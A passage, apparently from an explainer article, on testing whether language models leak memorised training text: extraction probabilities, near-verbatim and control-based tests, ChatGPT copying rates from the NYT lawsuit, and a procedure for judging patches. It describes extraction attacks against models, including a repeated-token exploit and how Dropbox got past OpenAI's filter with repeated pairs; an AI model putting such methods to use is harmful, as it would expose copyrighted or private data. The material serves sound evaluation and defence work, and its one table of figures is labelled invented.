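| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
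| SIQA (social common sense) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's researchers say that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from privacy, since VaultGemma uses those of Gemma 2. A non-private model with VaultGemma's exact design would have been a better comparison.

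VaultGemma's largest relative loss was on TriviaQA, where it scored little more than a quarter as much as Gemma 3. Feldman's argument would predict this. Many trivia answers appear on only a few pages, so a method that limits what a model can learn from any one page also limits how many of those answers it learns. Social common sense appears in some form in millions of texts, and the score on questions about it hardly fell, although guessing alone would get about a third of them right.

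A company could avoid most of this loss by training normally on web text and using differential privacy only when it fine-tunes the model. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records this way would have a privacy guarantee for those records, but not for anything the model had already memorised from the web. Google's researchers warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

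## How to test whether a fix has removed the risk

When a company calls a model private or an exploit patched, it could mean that the model has stored little training text, that attackers can no longer extract the text, or that ordinary users almost never see it. A fix can achieve one of these without the others. OpenAI's filter on repeated tokens made the published attack harder, but the text stayed in ChatGPT's weights, and most users had probably never seen any of it.

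Each claim needs its own measurement. A developer can test for stored text by computing how likely the model is to produce particular passages. A tester can measure vulnerability to attacks by trying several unrelated methods and counting how many of those passages come out within a fixed number of queries. Checking for leaks in ordinary use requires searching real or realistic outputs for long matches with the training data.

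### How likely a stored passage is to come out

The 50-and-50 test passes or fails each passage from one output. Extraction probability, the chance that one sampled output reproduces the passage, is more precise. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute it without generating text, by running the whole passage through the network once.

Suppose a passage has an extraction probability of 0.01. A tester who samples the model once will get something else 99 times out of 100, and may well record the passage as safe. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

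$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of extracting this passage at least once is 63 per cent after 100 attempts, 90 per cent after 230 and 95 per cent after 300. Repeating the test with greedy decoding would not reveal the memorisation, because greedy decoding gives the same output every time. If that output differs from the original by a comma, a thousand tests will all fail to reproduce the passage exactly.

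Testing many passages helps somewhat. Sampling each of 1,000 such passages once would produce about ten copies. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but the tester would still not know which of the other 990 passages were at risk.

The probability also shows how much a fix has achieved. In Cooper and colleagues' comparison, a passage with a probability of 0.5 should appear about once in every two samples, and one with a probability of 0.002 about once in every 500. A fix that lowered a passage's probability from 0.5 to 0.002 would mean an attacker needed about 250 times as many samples, but the text would still be in the model. Each probability applies only to a particular prompt and sampling method, so a different prompt might still produce the passage easily.

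### Near-verbatim copies

An attacker can still use a copy of a novel or a medical record if it is missing a comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all outputs that differ from a passage by at most a few tokens, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. In the *Gatsby* example from the beginning, Llama 1 13B gives the exact sentence a probability of 0.1431. A continuation that differs by one token has a probability of 0.1477, and another that differs by two tokens has a probability of 0.0671. Together the three account for more than a third of the model's outputs.

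Testers cannot check every near-copy separately. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples per passage.

The researchers instead adapted beam search. At each step, their program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. It can overlook near-copies but never counts the same one twice, so the total is a lower limit on the true probability. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *Gatsby*, it found 89.4 per cent of the probability that the researchers estimated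 from 10,000 samples, whereas 20 ordinary samples produced no copies.

Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B had an extraction probability of at least 0.001 for 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages when they required an exact copy, and for 2.57 per cent when they allowed small differences. For some passages, allowing small differences raised the probability from zero to over 0.85. The probability of an exact copy can be zero because they sampled each token from only the model's 40 most probable. If one token of the original is not among those 40, the model cannot produce an exact copy, even if it has memorised the rest.

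Testing for near-copies is particularly important after unlearning. If unlearning has made only the first token of a 50-token passage improbable, the model will very rarely produce an exact copy, but it might replace that token and continue with the other 49. A near-verbatim test would probably count that output as a copy. A developer could also check each token's probability and would see that only the first had changed.

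Comparing text can miss copying when the material is computer code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the name and inputs of functions from their training data and asked them to write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results. The researchers counted a function as memorised if the wording differed but at least 80 per cent of the results agreed, and if an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, could not do the same.

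Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of the functions met this definition, and a text comparison missed more than 90 per cent of those the agents had flagged. Some of these may reflect skill rather than memorisation, since the later version of a model has had more training and may be better at guessing what a function should do. Even so, a company worried about leaking a trading algorithm cannot rely on a search for matching lines.

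### Text that the model never trained on

Models trained from scratch without certain passages have still completed some of them word for word. One objection is that extraction therefore does not prove memorisation, and a tester might wrongly conclude that a fix failed to remove text from the weights when the text was never there.

Some tests can count a sentence as memorised even if the model has never seen it. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used this method to get a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2 13B. They then did the same with a remark that the model could not have seen, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson made it at the 2026 NBA Finals, years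 after the model was trained.

Their answer is to compare each passage with similar passages from outside the training data, which serve as controls. In their Wikipedia test, the controls dated from after the model's training cutoff. The tester computes the extraction probability of each control. If $s$ is the probability of the passage under test, $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are those of the $N$ controls, and $\#$ means "the number of", then

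$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{i:w_i\ge s\}}{N+1}$$

is the share of all $N+1$ passages that score at least as high as the one under test. Suppose there are 999 controls and four of them score at least as high. Then $\hat p$ is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the model had never trained on the passage, it would be just one more unseen text, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of ranking among the top five. A tester who accepts a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases would therefore count it as memorised.

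The controls can change the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B had memorised 2.64 per cent of the 50-token targets but only 1.06 per cent of the 10-token ones, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent and after subtracting the expected false alarms. Without controls, the shorter targets had appeared far more memorised than the longer ones.

For books, the researchers used a newer book by the same author as the control. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later book in the same series. They first removed its repeated quotations from "The Raven", because Llama 3.1 70B had almost certainly trained on that poem. The highest probability for any remaining control passage was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. By this standard, the model had memorised 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*,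 another book in the study, although it had trained on both. The method is more convincing than one that finds memorisation everywhere, because it can return a negative result for a book in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues also argue that the experiments behind the objection do not account for near-duplicates. If a training set contains the same paragraph with different punctuation, deleting the exact version does not make the paragraph new to the model. This reply is good, but it depends on the quality of the controls, and suitable controls may not exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. A passage that scores no higher than the controls may also remain in the weights, and another prompt might bring it out.

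A realistic target is for the patched model to give a removed passage about the same probability as the controls, which are comparable text that it never saw, rather than a probability of zero. The developer has to test the controls again on the patched model, because the fix may have changed their scores too.

### What an attacker can get

A low probability of extracting memorised text with one prompt does not rule out extracting it with another. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 6B both with random prompts and with the beginnings of passages from its training data. The random prompts recovered only about 36 per cent of the passages that the model completed when given their beginnings, and the completion test missed a quarter of the passages that the random prompts found.

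Mark-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, gives a rough estimate of how many memorised passages both tests missed. The completion test found 5,010 passages, and random prompts found 2,417, of which 1,799 had also been found by the completion test. The estimated total is $5{,}010\times2{,}417/1{,}799$, or about 6,700. The two tests together found 5,628, so by this estimate they missed about 1,100. The real number is likely to be higher, because a passage that is easy to extract with one method is often easy to extract with another, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

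A useful attack result therefore includes the number of different passages that at least one method recovered and the number of queries it took. The number of queries matters because few attackers could afford the several hundred billion tokens of output that random prompting needed to produce these figures.

Much of the recent evidence about attacks on OpenAI's models comes from court. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September in its defence against the *New York Times* and other publishers, describes a study by the company's own expert. He sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts targeting 19 randomly chosen articles and recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of their text. The publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts, some of them to models that OpenAI does not offer to the public. According to OpenAI, they recovered text from less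 than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average under 4.4 per cent of the text of each affected article.

These figures suggest that most of the articles are hard to extract. They are less informative about the exceptions, and a few texts account for most of what models have memorised. If one article in 100 were easy to extract, a random sample of 19 would include no such article 83 per cent of the time. The publishers' much larger study is better suited to finding these articles, but the summary of that study comes from the publishers' opponent.

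### What ordinary users see

Most people never try to extract memorised text, so a test of ordinary use needs prompts that do not invite copying. Barmina and colleagues compared such prompts with an attack on the same models. They used Comma, OLMo 3 and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish. The training data for all three is public, so the researchers could check every output against all of it.

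The everyday prompts were the kind of sentences a language learner might practise with. The researchers also took sentences from sources that resembled the models' training data but were not part of it, such as newer Wikipedia articles. They removed any sentence that occurred in the training data, which for OLMo 3 meant removing 826 of the 2,000 everyday English sentences. For the attack, they gave the models the first 50 tokens of training documents. They also had the models generate text with no prompt, or with one common word as the prompt.

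Each setting produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. The table shows the share of outputs that contained a match of at least 50 tokens with the training data, as a range across the models and collections.

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The beginning of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
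| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than the attack did, but prompts closer to the training data led to more. The highest figure, 41.4 per cent, came from OLMo 3 with no prompt. Most of that text was code and coding exercises, and chatbot users do not send empty messages. Not all the unprompted copying was boilerplate, though. For Comma, 6.6 per cent of unprompted outputs contained a long match that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1 per cent under attack.

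The researchers summarise the comparison with a propensity score. If $f^p$ is the rate of copying with ordinary prompts and $f^c$ is the rate under attack, the score is

$$\frac{f^p}{f^p+f^c}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal. For everyday and similar sentences, the scores for long matches were between 0.035 and 0.220. The score is a reasonable way to compare a model's ordinary behaviour with what it can do, but by itself it is a poor way to judge a fix. A fix that cut both rates by 90% would leave the score unchanged, and one that stopped only the attack would make it worse. The developer therefore has to report the two rates as well.

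The results also do not apply directly to chatbots, because all three models were base models. Barmina and colleagues say that chat training might raise or lower the rate. They did not test requests that name a document's title or author, which are common in ordinary use.

### The disputed rate for ChatGPT

The most direct evidence about a deployed chatbot is its conversations with users. In the same September 2026 brief, OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012 per cent, or one in about 830,000 conversations. OpenAI also reports that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 per cent, and that the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words.

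The lowest of those rates, from the Intercept's expert, would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million, so either the expert used a different denominator or the brief contains an error. In its brief in the related book cases, OpenAI (2026) gives a limit of 0.00007 per cent for the authors' books and says the copied text was typically a few dozen words.

If these figures are right, ChatGPT copied the publishers' articles extremely rarely, though a billion conversations at the stated rate would still contain 1,200 copies. The figures don't show how often it copied other training data, because the expert looked only for the articles in the lawsuit. He would have missed a recited software licence or a stranger's phone number. He also divided by all conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with news, so the rate among people who asked about a particular article could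 be much higher.

The parties also disagree about the sample. In a motion of July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include the *Times*, the Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis, allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those they had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they are unusable. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. If the redaction is as heavy as they allege, it could hide copying, because a search for exact text will miss a passage with words blacked out.

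In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, 8 to 50 times as many as OpenAI's expert later counted. The gap may be mostly a matter of definition, since a conversation that might support a claim need not contain an exact copy.

None of this isolates the effect of OpenAI's safeguards. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million outputs from before it began filtering for copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If an expert ran the same search on conversations from before and after the change, the difference would roughly measure the filter's effect for ordinary users. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026)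 reports that the two sides presented their arguments to the court in September, ahead of a possible trial.

### A procedure for judging a patch

To judge a patch, a tester needs passages that the model has definitely memorised. Suppose a developer has 1,000 of them, each with a much higher extraction probability than comparable unseen text. They should not all come from the attack being patched, because that would make the patch look better than it is. They should also exclude any passages used to design the fix, since a model may unlearn the 1,000 test passages and still retain millions of others.

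The developer first reruns the original exploit to see whether the patch has any effect. Next they change the feature the patch checks. For a filter on repeated tokens, they could try repeated pairs or similar tokens, as Dropbox did to get past OpenAI's first filter. They then try to extract the same passages with an unrelated method, such as an open request to continue a text.

The developer then tests the deployed system, the chat model without its filters, and the base model separately. If the chat model produces a passage and the deployed system does not, a filter is blocking it. If only the base model produces the passage, chat training is suppressing it. For example, ChatGPT completed 3.5 per cent of passages, while a sibling model completed 75 per cent. Finally, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the chat model on text that excludes the passages and tests it again.

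The table applies this to three possible fixes for the same chatbot. **All the figures are invented.** Each is the number of passages, out of 1,000, that the tester recovered in up to 300 attempts per passage. One fix adds filters that refuse repeated tokens and block exact copies. For the other two, the developer changed the base model, either by unlearning or by retraining it with less memorisation, and then repeated the chat training.

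| Test | No fix | Filters | Unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exploit, deployed system | 120 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered exploit, deployed system | 110 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Request to continue, deployed system | 40 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Request to continue, chat model without filters | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Beginning of the passage, base model | 780 | 780 | 4 | 3 |
| Beginning of the passage, fine-tuned copy | 640 | 640 | 590 | 4 |

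A developer who ran only the original exploit would probably choose the filters, because they are the cheapest fix and reduced the number of extracted passages to zero. But the altered exploit and the request to continue still produce a few near-copies that the filters miss. Without the filters, the chat model outputs as many passages as before and the base model still completes 780, so the filters have made the service safer without changing what is in the weights.

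Unlearning looks almost as good as retraining until the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model and recovers 590 passages. If the fine-tuning data contained none of them, the text must have survived in the model in some form. To rule out lucky guesses, the developer should run the same tests on 1,000 comparable passages that the model has never seen. If the base model and its fine-tuned copy each produce three of those, 590 is too many to be chance, but the retrained model's results of three and four are no evidence that anything is left.

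A repair like the one for Llama 2 might stop both versions of the exploit, but the request to continue would still recover about 40 passages, because that request does not depend on divergence.

Adding the rows together could count the same passage more than once. The developer should also compare the outputs with the whole training set, not just the 1,000 passages. When Barmina and colleagues gave models the beginnings of documents, only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of outputs contained the correct 50-token continuation, but 9.0 to 13.6 per cent contained a long match with something in the training data. Most of the copied text came from documents other than the ones used as prompts.

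### What a clean result proves

After a good fix, most of the tests will find nothing. Suppose that $N$ independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After 3,000 failed attempts, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

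This holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. The choice of repeated word changed the yield on ChatGPT more than a hundredfold, so thousands of failures with one word would be very weak evidence about another. Attackers also do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 always worked, 3,000 random attempts would miss it 74 per cent of the time, yet an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly and share it with others.

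The attempts also have to be independent. OpenAI's expert, for example, asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. If every output were independent, the copying rate would be below about one in 23,000. But there were nearly 100 outputs for each article, and if a model has not memorised an article, asking about it 100 times adds hardly any information. If we count articles instead of outputs, such prompts would probably produce copying for no more than 0.4 per cent of articles, which is still up to about 4,000 for a publisher with a million.

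### What developers report and what outsiders can test

Cooper and colleagues describe the completion test with greedy decoding as the standard measure in companies' reports on new models. Google used it in its 2025 reports on Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, counting approximate copies as well as exact ones and checking the memorised text for personal information. The Gemini report also includes the repeated-token test, which covers the original exploit. In the same year, the developers of Apertus reported how well their models could complete passages that they had deliberately repeated in the training data. None of these tests would reveal whether text comes back after fine-tuning. In its 2026 court filings, OpenAI did report measurements of ordinary use and adversarial prompting, but the models in the book cases range only from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and the filings were written as a legal defence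 rather than as documentation for a current product.

Outsiders can rerun an exploit and vary it, as Dropbox did. They can also estimate the probability of extracting a passage by sampling, but making 300 attempts for each of 1,000 passages takes 300,000 queries. Someone with the weights can calculate those probabilities with 1,000 passes through the network. Outsiders cannot test the base model unless the company releases it, and they cannot switch off the filters to see what the chat model would have produced. They can fine-tune a copy only if the company sells that service or publishes the weights.

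Outside testers without the training data have to infer that a passage was in it, usually by finding copies on the web. Only the company has the conversations that would show what ordinary users see. Even a lawsuit gives limited access. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search its training data, then let them inspect the data only on laptops it provided, in a single room in San Francisco. They now allege that OpenAI had been running such searches since before the first of them sued.
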